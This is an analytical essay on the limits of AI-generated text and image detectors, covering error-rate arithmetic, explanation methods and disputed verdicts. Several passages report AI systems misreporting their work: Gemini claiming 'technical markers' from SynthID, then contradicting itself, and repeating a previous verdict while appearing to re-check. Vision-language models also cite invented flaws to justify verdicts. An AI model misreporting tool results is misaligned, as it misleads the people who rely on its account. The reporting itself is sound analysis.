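At 200 tokens, the log-likelihood scores had a spread (standard deviation) of 0.42 for human texts and 0.46 for AI texts, and the averages were 0.46 apart. The method would need 5.5 times as much text, or about 1,100 tokens. A method that picks up a wider gap between human and AI texts needs far less, so better detectors can succeed on texts where these fail.

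### Many writers instead of one

The two papers from 2023 treat human writing as a single source. A university receives essays from thousands of people and usually doesn't know how each of them writes. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, works out what follows if some of them write very much like a chatbot. If a share π of students are within a distance δ of AI text, a detector's average false positive rate is at least

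f ≥ π × (c − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students write in a way that is within a distance of 0.05 of AI text, and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. It must then wrongly flag at least 7.5% of honest essays, or 750 if 10,000 students each hand in one. If the university instead requires a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student, and the closest student's writing is 0.05 from AI text, the detector can catch no more than 6% of AI essays.

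The reasoning is sound, but nobody has measured π or δ, and Garland presents the figures as illustrations. Garland argues that they are realistic by citing the 61% of TOEFL essays that seven detectors flagged in 2023. Those detectors were weak, and Garland notes elsewhere that a classifier's failure to separate two groups doesn't prove the groups are close. Low error rates do limit the overlap. If a detector catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones, no more than about 1 student in 850 can be within 0.05 of AI text. But the low rates measured so far come mainly from published writing, so they are weak evidence about a class of language learners.

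### Edited text and images

According to the 2023 reply, more text will eventually make detection possible, but this can fail once somebody edits the text. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty (a different Chakraborty) and Tewari (2026) calculate how much of the text must be replaced to make detection impossible at any length.

Suppose that, in every context, an AI is at most 1.25 times as likely as a certain human writer to choose any given word. The writer's choices are then equivalent to a mixture of 80% AI choices and 20% other words in the right proportions. Replacing 20% of the AI's words in exactly those proportions produces text that no detector can tell from the writer's. In general, if r is the largest such ratio for the human writer who is closest to the AI, the boundary is

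share replaced = 1 − 1/r

Below the boundary, both kinds of error shrink towards zero as the text gets longer. The boundary describes a worst case, since a real editor doesn't know the proportions. The theory also suggested limiting how much any single word can count as evidence of a human author. When Li and colleagues replaced 20% of AI text with human passages at random positions, this limit raised Binoculars' catch rate by 27 percentage points at a 5% false positive rate.

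*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) extends both the AUROC limit and the reply to it from text to images. But the reply is of little use to a fact-checker who has one photo and can't collect more samples from the same source. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues prove in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) that if a generator reproduced the distribution of real photos exactly, no detector could do better than always guessing the more common class.

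They also trained one type of generator on 19 sets of tiny images. Its output was hardest to detect when the set was very simple, because it copied those images almost perfectly, or very varied, because the real differences between images made its errors hard to distinguish. Detection became easier at higher resolution, as it does with longer texts. A large network they retrained for the task was nearly perfect on most of the sets, so these generators were still far from the theoretical limit.

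Editing also lowers the best performance that any detector can achieve on images. Yao (2026) proves in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* that the best possible margin between real photos and edited fakes equals the total variation distance between the photos and the closest distribution that the permitted edits can produce.

### Human text that is certainly human

A school can't learn from theory how often the detector it bought makes mistakes. Somebody has to run the detector on items of known origin. Text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is almost certainly human, but testers usually have only the author's word for anything later. Most tests therefore take their human samples only from the earlier period.

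A test on older text can't show how a detector classifies text by someone who writes without a chatbot but has picked up chatbot vocabulary. People have since changed how they write. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, reviews research on words that became much more common after 2022, such as "delve" and "intricate". Some declined sharply in early 2024, once they had a reputation as signs of AI, while others, such as "significant", kept rising. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that "is" and "are" have gradually become rarer in research abstracts, and attributes this to language models' influence. Some of the change comes from AI-written text, but people also pick up words they read and hear.

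A change in style alone can raise or lower a detector's false positive rate. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared manuscripts by non-native English speakers before and after professional editing. Among manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, editing raised the share that Fast-DetectGPT flagged from 25% to 32%, but lowered the share that a trained classifier called MAGE flagged from 17% to 8%. The writers and the content were the same, and no chatbot was involved. This makes it hard to predict whether recent changes in human writing have made a particular detector more or less accurate.

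Testing on recent text doesn't resolve this. Pangram's flags on the recent abstracts that Karr and colleagues collected could all be right or all be wrong, because nobody knows which authors used AI. Researchers could watch volunteers write new essays without AI, but people may write differently under supervision, and such samples would be small. Testers can take new photographs themselves, though many phones now enhance pictures with AI.

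### Prompts, versions and uncounted errors

Testers can easily get text they know is AI-written by generating it themselves. But they also choose the prompts, which can determine whether a detector catches the text. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed AI passages only when the prompt included five passages by an author to imitate, although the topics were the same across prompts. Such tests can't give the miss rate for students' essays, because nobody knows what mix of prompts students use, and those who hide their use of AI are unlikely to give researchers a representative sample.

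Companies can also update their detectors without notice, so Epoch AI recorded the versions it tested. Pangram retired one of those versions, 3.3.2, about three months later. Jabarian and Imas expect their results to go out of date and recommend routine public audits, similar to bank stress tests.

Even a detector with a mathematically guaranteed false positive rate may have a different rate on other texts. Janga and Zhan set thresholds by comparing each text's score with those of known human texts of the same length, much as SynthID's reader does with unmarked pictures. Over 300 random splits of the data, the false positive rate averaged 5%, as intended. But the guarantee covers only the mixture of texts used to set the threshold. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news items. A threshold chosen for one length can also fail at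 another. With its threshold for 200 tokens, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of human texts that were 10 tokens long.

Once a detector is in use, its errors mostly go uncounted. An honest student and a dishonest one may both deny using AI, and a teacher has no reason to investigate an AI essay that the detector passed. The school sees only how many essays the detector flags. With b for the base rate,

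share flagged = bc + (1 − b)f

If a detector flags 5% of a school's essays, the school can't tell from that number alone how many essays are AI-written, how often the detector flags human writing, or how much AI text it misses. Perhaps 5% of the essays are AI-written and the detector is always right, or perhaps nobody used AI and every flag is wrong. The school could estimate the false positive rate, f, by running its students' essays from before ChatGPT through the same detector, but that would not show how much AI text it misses. Wheeler argues in a blog post about Pangram that only the false positive rate can be estimated from real documents, because nobody knows how many recent ones are AI-written.

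### How many error-free items a claim needs

Small tests can't confirm very low error rates. If a detector's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent items is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, an error-free test rules out any rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Test without a false positive | Items | Highest rate still possible |
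|---|---|---|
| Hive and Sightengine on NewsGuard's authentic photos | 15 | 18% |
| Pangram and GPTZero on Epoch AI's human passages | 495 | 0.6% |
| Pangram on Jabarian and Imas's novel excerpts and résumés | 1,192 | 0.25% |
| Length of test needed for a claim of 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 0.01% |

A detector whose error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would rarely pass even a 30,000-item test, which allows no errors. It would make three on average and have only a 5% chance of making none. If it made one error, the test would need about 47,000 items to support the claim. A company can expect to pass the 30,000-item test only if its detector is much better than advertised. A detector with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass about three times in four.

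Pooling tests gives a more precise estimate of the false-flag rate. The seven tests of Pangram on older public texts produced 3 false flags in about 38,000 texts, which fits the company's claim of 1 in 10,000 but also fits a rate as high as 1 in 5,000. More than half of those texts were webpages, so the total is much weaker evidence about essays. Wheeler cites a rate of 1 in 800 for Pangram on legal briefs. If that was a single flag among 800 briefs, it doesn't refute the company's claim, because a detector with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would falsely flag at least one brief in a sample that size about 8% of the time.

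The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent. Epoch AI took five passages from each of 99 authors. If a detector tends to flag all of an author's passages or none, the test contains only 99 independent items, and the highest error rate consistent with the results rises from 0.6% to 3%.

Detectors have to be tested separately on each group of writers. Confirming a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 for non-native English writers would take about 30,000 texts by such writers, with none wrongly flagged. The 2023 study that made the issue public used 91 texts by non-native writers.

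## Why a single decision is hard to explain

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client. The client replied that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw told Johnston that she had written it all herself. The client hired someone else, citing experience and fit, but McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. She could learn from error rates how often such flags are wrong, but not what in her text triggered them, so she has had to guess. She now avoids em dashes, which she had used for decades, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope that inconsistency looks human.

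Her guess may be wrong. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Johnston that em dashes, the word "delve" and ideas grouped in threes can all contribute to a text being flagged. But detectors weigh patterns across a whole piece, so an em dash by itself means little.

### Many small influences

A trained classifier contains no list of reasons that its maker could share. Pangram's *Can you avoid AI detection through editing?* (2025) describes the company's detector as sensitive to "thousands of tiny signals", from the frequency of certain words to the organisation of the whole document.

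Suppose a much simpler detector checks 1,000 signals. Each one adds 0.05 to the raw score if it points to AI and subtracts 0.05 if it points to a person. In McGraw's sample, 550 point to AI and 450 to a person, so the raw score is 5, which the usual formula, 1 / (1 + e^−x), converts to 0.993. If one of the 550 had pointed the other way, the score would still round to 0.993, and if ten had, it would be 0.982. Because no single signal made the difference, the full explanation is a list of all 1,000, most of which McGraw could also find in other people's writing.

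Real networks are even harder to explain, because their signals don't simply add up.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it names what affected the score, and plausible if people find it convincing. "The essay is full of em dashes" is plausible even if the score would be the same without them. The list of 1,000 signals is faithful, but few people would learn anything from it.

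Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the feature it names and checking whether the detector's score changes. They test whether it is plausible by asking people if they find it convincing. An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. A convincing but unfaithful explanation can do harm because it makes a mistaken verdict look well founded.

Some products highlight suspicious phrases. Pangram, for example, marks "AI Phrases", which appear much more often in AI text than in human text. The company says it identifies these phrases after the verdict and that the prediction model doesn't use them directly. Removing them therefore won't lower the score. The highlights may accurately reflect how language models write, but a teacher who points one out to a student is citing something that did not directly produce the flag. GPTZero advertises "plain-language explanations"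 of how a text overlaps with AI writing. Such an overlap may have affected the score, but its presence alone doesn't show that it did.

GLTR's colours, by contrast, are faithful by design, because they show word ranks and the tool gives no further verdict. But they can't explain a trained classifier's verdict.

### LIME and SHAP

Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributed to a score. They work on any detector because they only need to run it many times on altered copies of the text.

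LIME makes, say, 1,000 copies of the text with random words hidden in each, and records the detector's score for every copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts a copy's score based on which words are visible. By default, it shows the user the ten words with the largest weights.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It imagines adding the words to the text one at a time, in every possible order:

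contribution of a word = average over all orders of (score just after adding it − score just before)

Suppose a text contains two stock phrases, and a detector scores it 0.9 with either or both of them and 0.1 with neither. Deleting one phrase leaves the score at 0.9, so a deletion test assigns no importance to either. SHAP averages each phrase's effect over both orders in which the two can be added. The first phrase added raises the score by 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.4. Both results are correct. A student who wants to know whether they would have been flagged without a particular phrase needs the deletion test, while a method like SHAP shows how much each phrase contributed to the score.

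*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) tested both methods, along with Anchor, on two trained classifiers and a cut-down DetectGPT. Anchor produces rules such as "if the text contains 'delve', the detector will usually flag it". One test used documents that mixed human and ChatGPT sentences. If the detector called a mixed document machine-written, the word that the explanation ranked highest should have come from a ChatGPT sentence.

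They also recruited 36 students with a background in computer science, who studied a detector's verdicts on some documents and predicted its verdicts on others. The students then saw explanations of the verdicts they had studied, and predicted again.

| | Random | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top word came from the right kind of sentence | 57% | 55% | 59% | 69% |
| Agreement between repeated runs (1 = identical) | −0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
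| Students' accuracy before explanations | – | 74% | 69% | 76% |
| Students' accuracy after explanations | – | 64% | 70% | 78% |
| "I understand why" (out of 5) | – | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

The students liked LIME best, but it made them significantly worse at predicting the detector's decisions. LIME also did no better than chance on the hybrid documents and often highlighted different words when run again on the same text. SHAP was more faithful and more stable, but the students' small improvement with it could easily be due to chance.

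Another test shows how hard it is to measure faithfulness. Hiding the ten words that SHAP ranked highest reversed about half of the detectors' correct verdicts, but so did hiding ten random words. The documents were only 50 to 150 words long, so ten gaps may distort the text enough to change the verdict, whichever words are hidden.

The detectors in this study were small and dated from 2019 to 2023, so LIME and SHAP may do better or worse on current products. The students were also predicting the detector's verdict, not who wrote the text. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing these explanations to untrained users, but consider them useful for developers inspecting a model or dataset. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) also recommends this use, since attributions across many texts can show whether a detector has learned signs of authorship or only the style of one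 collection.

Some newer systems turn attributions into sentences. In *NotAI.AI* (2026), a language model receives a detector's verdict and the strongest SHAP contributions, and writes an explanation from them. Automatic checks of 500 explanations found none that reversed the direction of a contribution, and on average the explanations covered 98.4% of the evidence supplied. These checks show that the language model summarised its input accurately, but they don't show that the verdict was right. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) reports that some of the detector's inputs are themselves scores from a neural network. When such a score contributes most, the explanation doesn't include why that network gave a high score.

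### Heat maps on images

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the regions that supposedly led to the verdict. One method, occlusion, covers the picture patch by patch and records how far the score falls. Gradient methods such as Grad-CAM use the network's internal values to calculate which regions affect the score most.

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a map could serve as evidence. They built a detector for fake photographs in marketplace reviews, because customers may submit such photographs to get a refund. If the marketplace rejects a photo, it may have to justify the decision on appeal. The researchers deleted regions in the order each map ranked them and measured how far the detector's raw score fell. If deleting the highlighted region lowers a score by 2 points and deleting a random region of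 the same size lowers it by 0.5, the map has an advantage of 1.5 over a random one. To pass, a map needed an advantage clearly above zero over many pictures.

Of 17 maps, 12 passed the test on photographs with a local AI edit and 8 passed on fully generated pictures. Methods such as occlusion, which alter the picture and track how the score changes, performed best. No version of Grad-CAM beat random maps on either kind of picture. Kuturin and colleagues regard the test as a minimum and write that passing it is "not yet a faithful explanation". They didn't study whether the maps help moderators make better decisions.

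The results also depended on the detector. An earlier version labelled 96 of 100 edited photos real, and no map of its decisions beat a random one. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) also found, across fakes from 20 generators, that the better a detector recognised a generator's fakes, the more faithful its Grad-CAM maps were (a correlation of 0.94). For generators it could not recognise, the highlighted regions were unrelated to what moved the score. A map is therefore least reliable where the verdict is most likely to be wrong, and readers cannot tell this by looking at the map.

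The two studies reached different conclusions about Grad-CAM, possibly because they used different kinds of fakes. In the second study, Grad-CAM succeeded most clearly on face swaps, which change one compact region. A fully generated picture has traces of generation across the whole frame, so the verdict may not depend on any single region.

*AI-Generated Images* (2026) compares heat maps with the regions that 100 people marked as reasons for their own judgments. This tests whether a map seems plausible to people, but not whether it faithfully shows what the detector used. A detector that relies on invisible compression traces might produce a map that matches people's marks by coincidence, or a faithful map that makes no sense to anyone.

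### Reasons written by language models

General-purpose models that accept images can generate written explanations of their verdicts. These are the easiest kind of explanation to read, and readers may be more likely to overrate them than other kinds.

In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to judge whether each of 66 photographs of faces and 132 AI versions of them was AI-generated, and to give a one-sentence reason each time. The best models were very accurate. Claude Fable 5 recognised every AI portrait, though it also labelled 15 of the 66 photographs AI. But across 3,738 written reasons, the cues the models cited depended on their verdicts rather than on whether the image was actually AI-generated. A model that mistakes a photograph for a fake may cite unnaturally smooth skin,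 just as it would for a generated face, so the reason doesn't help a reader notice the mistake.

Kim and colleagues also ran the test six times with different labelled examples at the start. On average, a model changed its verdict at least once on about a quarter of the images. Some changes were due to the examples, and others to random variation between runs. The models had to give a reason every time, so for many images the same model justified both verdicts.

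A model may also detect that a picture is flawed without being able to identify the flaw. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pictures with visible flaws. For each picture, the models answered up to four multiple-choice questions, written by people to check whether a model had understood the flaw. The strongest model flagged 99.37% of the flawed pictures but answered every question correctly for only 53.26% of them. Models that readily reported flaws often reported them in flawless pictures too.

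The way researchers count errors can hide such inventions. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) reports that the reasons for image verdicts were wrong less than 5% of the time, but it counts a set of reasons as correct if at least one is valid. A set of four reasons passes even if three are invented, though someone defending a genuine photo would have to answer all four. The most common failure was adding invented reasons like these, such as "unnatural textures" in a normal part of the picture.

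*Defake-o3* (2026) calls many of the written reasons given for verdicts "speculative" and tries to make them verifiable. Its model zooms in on suspicious regions before deciding, and is rewarded in training for claims that the picture supports. This should reduce invented flaws, but the model may still cite a real flaw that played no part in its verdict.

Researchers can test whether a cited flaw determined the model's answer by removing the flaw and asking again. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated this test for ordinary questions about pictures. Their system extracts the objects or features that a model cites, edits each one out with a generative tool, and checks whether the answer and explanation change as they should. On 120 examples, models often cited things that had not determined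 their answers. The test would be hard to apply to AI-image detection, because editing a photograph with a generative tool adds the traces that a detector looks for.

### Evidence that a reader can check

Creo and Ranganath built a text detector, TELL, that marks passages and comments on each before giving its verdict. They imagine a professor who has only a score of "95% AI" and can't defend her accusation at a hearing. In their main example, TELL marks a passage for describing two servers and then calling one of them the client. The professor can check this contradiction herself and decide how much it counts as evidence, given that people also contradict themselves. She can do this without trusting the detector, so it matters less whether the contradiction really determined TELL's verdict.

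TELL's training rewards correct labels and comments that another language model finds credible. In part of the training, TELL received the correct label in advance and had to produce comments to go with it. This may teach it to recognise good evidence, but it also gives it practice in justifying a given conclusion. Five language models preferred TELL's comments to those of human experts in 72.3% of comparisons, on criteria that included plausibility and whether a claim could be proved false. Creo and Ranganath could not afford human judges and didn't test whether the comments were faithful. They also warn that explanations can anchor people to a wrong verdict. When they examined some of TELL's mistakes, they often found nothing in the text that would have shown a reader whether a human or an AI wrote it.

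There is little evidence that explanations help people judge better. In a test of *LayLens* (2025), which explains deepfake images in simple language, 80% of the 15 participants felt more confident about spotting deepfakes in future. But all ten images they saw were manipulated, so the test could not show whether they had become better at telling fakes from real pictures or just more suspicious.

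### One essay, three verdicts

Users who can't see inside a detector can still change the input and see how the verdict changes. deBoer did this after a reader accused him of using AI for part of an essay that he says he wrote alone. Pangram classified the full essay, about 5,000 words, as 100% human, but classified a section of about 300 words on the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates as 100% AI. When deBoer split that section into smaller pieces, Pangram classified them as 100% human. The verdicts on the full essay and the section contradict each other, yet Pangram marked both as high-confidence.

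This can happen without any randomness in the detector. Suppose a detector starts with a raw score of −3, so it leans towards "human" when it has little evidence. Each 100 words of the Coates section add 2, and each 100 words of the rest of the essay subtract 1. If the detector reads the essay in 300-word segments, a segment may contain only half of the Coates section.

| What the detector reads | Raw score | Score | Verdict |
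|---|---|---|---|
| The 300-word section | −3 + 6 = 3 | 0.95 | AI |
| 100 words of it | −3 + 2 = −1 | 0.27 | Human |
| 150 words of it and 150 words of the rest | −3 + 3 − 1.5 = −1.5 | 0.18 | Human |

One fixed rule produces all three verdicts. Pangram's rule is certainly more complicated, but the company's founder confirmed in a reply to deBoer that the detector divides texts into segments. He wrote that Pangram 3.3 processes roughly 150 to 350 words at a time and labels the whole segment AI if it finds major signs of AI in it. This explains why deBoer got a verdict of 100% AI for a passage in which ChatGPT had written 71 of 310 words. The founder agreed that this was not ideal and said the next version would handle it better. He also said that short texts give the detector much less information and that the company could do more to make this clear to users.

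deBoer also spent about 15 minutes writing a 100-word paragraph that Pangram would flag, and succeeded. The founder compared this to putting a gun-shaped object in a bag to set off an airport scanner. He argued that deliberate cases should be kept apart from the error rate on ordinary writing. That is fair as far as the error rate goes, since a text written to trigger a flag is not a random sample. But deBoer's point is that some people, such as second-language writers, may naturally write like this. His paragraph shows that a person can produce text that Pangram flags with high confidence. It doesn't show how many people do so without trying.

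Even the meaning of a detector's score can change. Spero (2025), in *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI*, told teachers that a Pangram score of 99% meant 99% confidence that AI had written some of the text. By the time of deBoer's test, the percentage meant the share of the text that Pangram attributed to AI. A teacher who had learned the old meaning would have misread the new reports.

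How an image file was saved can also be part of the reason a detector flagged it. Kuturin and colleagues saved 3,000 real and generated pictures with eight different compression histories. Their best detector's score for the typical picture hardly changed, but for 33% of the pictures the verdict was different under at least one history.

### When a chatbot reports the result

A watermark reader's decision should be easier to explain than a classifier's, because the reader looks for one known mark. But Google directs most people to check for its SynthID watermark through its chatbot, Gemini, which runs the reader and generates its own description of the result.

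In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted a version of the same scene in which she looked composed. In *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026), The Intercept reports that it asked Gemini to check the White House picture for SynthID. Gemini answered that "technical markers" in the file showed that someone had used Google's AI to alter her appearance, and The Intercept published this. When its reporters repeated the check after publication, Gemini called the picture an authentic photograph, did not mention SynthID, and described the crying woman as stoic. Less than an hour later, it answered that according to SynthID the picture was not made with Google's AI.

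Google's staff could not reproduce the first answer and did not explain the discrepancy. The picture was certainly altered, but it is unclear whether Google's AI altered it. SynthID may have found a mark at first and missed it later, or it may have first reported a mark that wasn't there. Gemini may also have misreported the result or, in its second answer, not used the SynthID reader at all. The phrase "technical markers" doesn't show what the reader returned, although it sounds like a forensic finding.

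Later that year, the fact-checking site Lead Stories found a fault in how Gemini reported results. *Warning* describes four chats in which Schenk uploaded a real picture or video and an AI-generated one, in varying order, and asked about SynthID each time. In all four, Gemini repeated its first conclusion for the second file, even though the screen indicated that it was contacting a detection tool again. A real photo uploaded after an AI image got a false positive, and an AI image uploaded after a real photo got a false negative. Google told Lead Stories in July 2026 that it had fixed the fault, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

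The fault doesn't obviously explain what happened to The Intercept, because Gemini's first answer in that case distinguished between several files. But it shows that an error can arise between the SynthID reader's output and the chatbot's reply. OpenAI offers its SynthID reader as a separate website, which avoids relaying the result through a chatbot. Someone who relies on a chatbot's report should at least keep the file, the exact question and the reply. Google repeatedly asked The Intercept for the wording of its first question, which The Intercept had not kept.

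### What a fair hearing can use

A student at a misconduct hearing can't dispute thousands of signals, and a convincing explanation of the detector's decision may not be the real one. Evidence of how the work was made is more useful to the panel. For an essay, this includes notes, drafts and the version history that many word processors keep. GPTZero sells a "Writing Report" that replays how a text was written. For a photograph, the evidence includes the original camera file and the pictures taken just before and after.

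A detailed version history can greatly weaken the case against a flagged student. In the school example from the first section, a flagged essay had a 91% chance of being AI-written, or odds of 10 to 1. Suppose 40% of honest students can produce such a history, but only 4% of those who handed in an AI essay can. If the history is independent of the detector's score, producing one cuts the odds by a factor of ten, to even, or a 50% chance. Failing to produce one raises the chance only from 91% to 94%, because most honest students can't produce one either. A panel should therefore give real weight to a good history but hold little against a student who wrote by hand or in a program that saves no drafts.

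A version history records typing but not where the ideas came from. Crossed-out arguments, reordered paragraphs and notes on sources are better evidence than hours spent in the document. The panel can also ask the student to explain her argument and choice of sources, though an honest student can do badly because of nervousness or a weak memory.

If the panel considers the score at all, it needs the detector's name and version, the threshold, the exact text the detector scored, and the false positive rate on similar work. The exact text matters because the verdict on an extract can differ from the verdict on the whole, as deBoer's results show. The student should be able to see all of this before the hearing and have time to respond.

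Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, had to close submissions temporarily in 2023 because the magazine was receiving so many AI-written stories. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but thinks some could help editors who check the results. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he told Johnston. An editor can reject a story without holding a hearing or proving anything about its author, which makes a wrong flag less damaging. The writer can still lose work, as McGraw believes she did, and a writer who gets an ordinary rejection may never learn that a detector was involved.

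## Why unexplained verdicts raise suspicion of deliberate bias

People who can't learn why a detector flagged their work have to guess. McGraw, for example, blamed her em dashes. When the flagged item is a war photograph or a politician's post, people may guess that the detector's maker favors one side. Three public disputes since 2023 have given them reason to wonder whether this happens.

### Three disputed verdicts

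In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli prime minister's office published a photograph of what it said was the burnt body of a baby. AI or Not, a free detector, labelled the picture AI-generated, and people on X cited the verdict to call the photograph fake. They had some reason to distrust official statements. According to 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*, Israel and President Joe Biden had said that Hamas beheaded 40 babies, nobody had published evidence of this, and the White House had since withdrawn the claim.

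Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, said the photograph showed no sign of AI. Atienza reports in *Post Falsely Claim Image Of Burned Israeli Child Are AI Generated* that the fact-checking site Check Your Fact ran it through several other detectors, including Hive, and they classified it as human-made. A verification tool for journalists showed no sign of alteration, and a second fact-checking team, at the Estonia-based outlet Provereno, agreed. These checks settled the question of the photograph's authenticity as well as such checks can, but they didn't explain why the detector AI or Not had flagged it.

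The second dispute began in March 2026, during the Iran war, with a rumour that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died. People thought they saw six fingers on his hand in a televised address and concluded that the footage was AI-generated. On 15 March he posted a video of himself in a Jerusalem café, showing five fingers on each hand. Users ran the video through Hive, which rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and some shared the score as proof that he was dead.

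The video is almost certainly genuine. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) compared it with footage of the café from September 2025 and found the same beams and shelves. The café posted its own pictures of the visit. GetReal Security, a detection company that Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI in the video or its sound. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results from their analysis, but established that a screen on the counter showed a date in 2026, which sceptics had misread as 2024.

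The Indian fact-checking site BOOM also worked through the human rights group WITNESS to have three expert teams examine the video. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that none found significant evidence of AI. Some of the teams' tools had flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They could dismiss that warning because they knew which part of the picture had caused it, which someone who had only Hive's 96.9% would not know.

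The three teams thought a phone's portrait mode had blurred the background. Blachez and colleagues also suspect that Hive flagged the video because a filter or light edit had blurred the background. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because Hive didn't answer NewsGuard's two emails about it.

The third dispute concerned a watermark reader. On 7 October 2026, Google opened a public website for checking SynthID marks (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site covers only images made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026). Two weeks later, Full Fact reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

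The evidence here is weaker than in the other two cases, because a politician who had used AI might well deny it, though Google's update gives the denials some support. Professional editing is one possible cause of false flags. Berg (2026) reported to Google in February that SynthID's detector was flagging authentic photographs edited with the masking tools in Adobe Lightroom Classic. Berg's report shows no public confirmation from Google, and the problem may have nothing to do with the politicians' images. But if Berg is right, a party that employs professional photographers would get more false flags than one that posts snapshots, even though nobody designed the detector to treat the parties differently.

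### From a mistake to a motive

Supporters of Israel could point out that the first two errors both hurt their side. But accusing the detector's maker of deliberate bias requires two more claims. The detector must be wrong about one side more often than the other, and its maker must have either caused the difference on purpose or found it and chosen to keep it.

Anecdotes are poor evidence that a detector is biased, because people mostly notice and share the errors that hurt them. Suppose supporters of two rival parties each check 5,000 genuine pictures of their own politicians, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of each set, or 50 pictures. If supporters see only the errors shared by their own side, they see 50 errors against their party and none against the other.

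Hive's mistake about the café video hurt Israel, but its verdict on the 2023 photograph was right and supported Israel's account. Someone who knows only about the video might suspect a bias against Israel that the other case doesn't support. Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates AI-generated media, told Chowdhury that people often start with a conclusion and look for evidence that fits. When somebody refuted one claim about the Netanyahu videos, they moved on to the next without reconsidering the rest.

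The second claim is harder to support, because accidental and deliberate slants can produce the same errors. Suppose an observer is 90% confident that a detector wrongly flags 1% of real photographs from each side. The observer sees a 9% chance that the rate for one side is 3% by accident, and a 1% chance that it is 3% by design. The detector then flags a randomly chosen real photograph from that side. Bayes' rule gives the updated probabilities in the middle column below.

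| Explanation | Before any flag | After one wrong flag | After a large test has ruled out equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 90% | 75% | 0% |
| Accidental gap | 9% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Deliberate gap | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |

The starting figures are invented, but the ratio between the last two rows stays at 9 to 1 because the flags are equally probable under both explanations, so both rows are multiplied by the same number. More wrong flags can convince the observer that a gap exists, but they don't make intent more likely relative to accident. Only evidence that is more probable under one explanation, such as an instruction in a company's internal messages, can change the ratio.

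### Four causes of the same gap

Chance alone produces lopsided results in small samples. If a detector makes four mistakes on equal numbers of photographs from two sides, and each mistake is equally likely to fall on either side, the split will be 3 to 1 or worse 62.5% of the time, and all four will fall on the same side 12.5% of the time. Even if Google's detector had wrongly flagged five images, all from a single party, chance would produce a split that one-sided about 6% of the time between two parties that posted equally often.

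Skewed training data can make a detector flag one side's photographs more often than the other's, even if its developers never thought about the conflict, and this gap can persist in larger samples. Networks trained on GenImage, for example, learned to treat JPEG compression as a sign of authenticity. Such a network would be more likely to flag photographs from the side whose photographers publish lightly compressed files than from a side whose pictures mostly came through messaging apps, which compress images.

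The threshold also affects how large a gap appears. Suppose genuine photographs from one side score 0.2 on average and those from the other score 0.245, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. At a threshold of 0.433, the detector wrongly flags about 1% of the first group and 3% of the second. Raising the threshold to 0.533 cuts the rates to about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 500. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to less than 0.2, but the second group's rate is now more than four times the first group's, up from three times. If the maker announced that it had almost closed the gap and a critic replied that the disparity had grown, both would be right.

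A maker who wanted a biased detector could mislabel some of the training examples or set a lower threshold for certain sources. Leaving a known gap in place because the maker preferred it would also be deliberate bias. In each case, the error counts would look the same as if the bias were unintended.

Ordinary software faults can also look like deliberate bias. Lead Stories (2026) found a fault in Gemini that made it repeat its conclusion about one file for the next, and staff could reproduce this with different images and videos. Someone who checked a known fake and then a genuine photograph of a favourite politician would have seen the photograph flagged as fake, while checking them in the reverse order would have let the fake pass as genuine.

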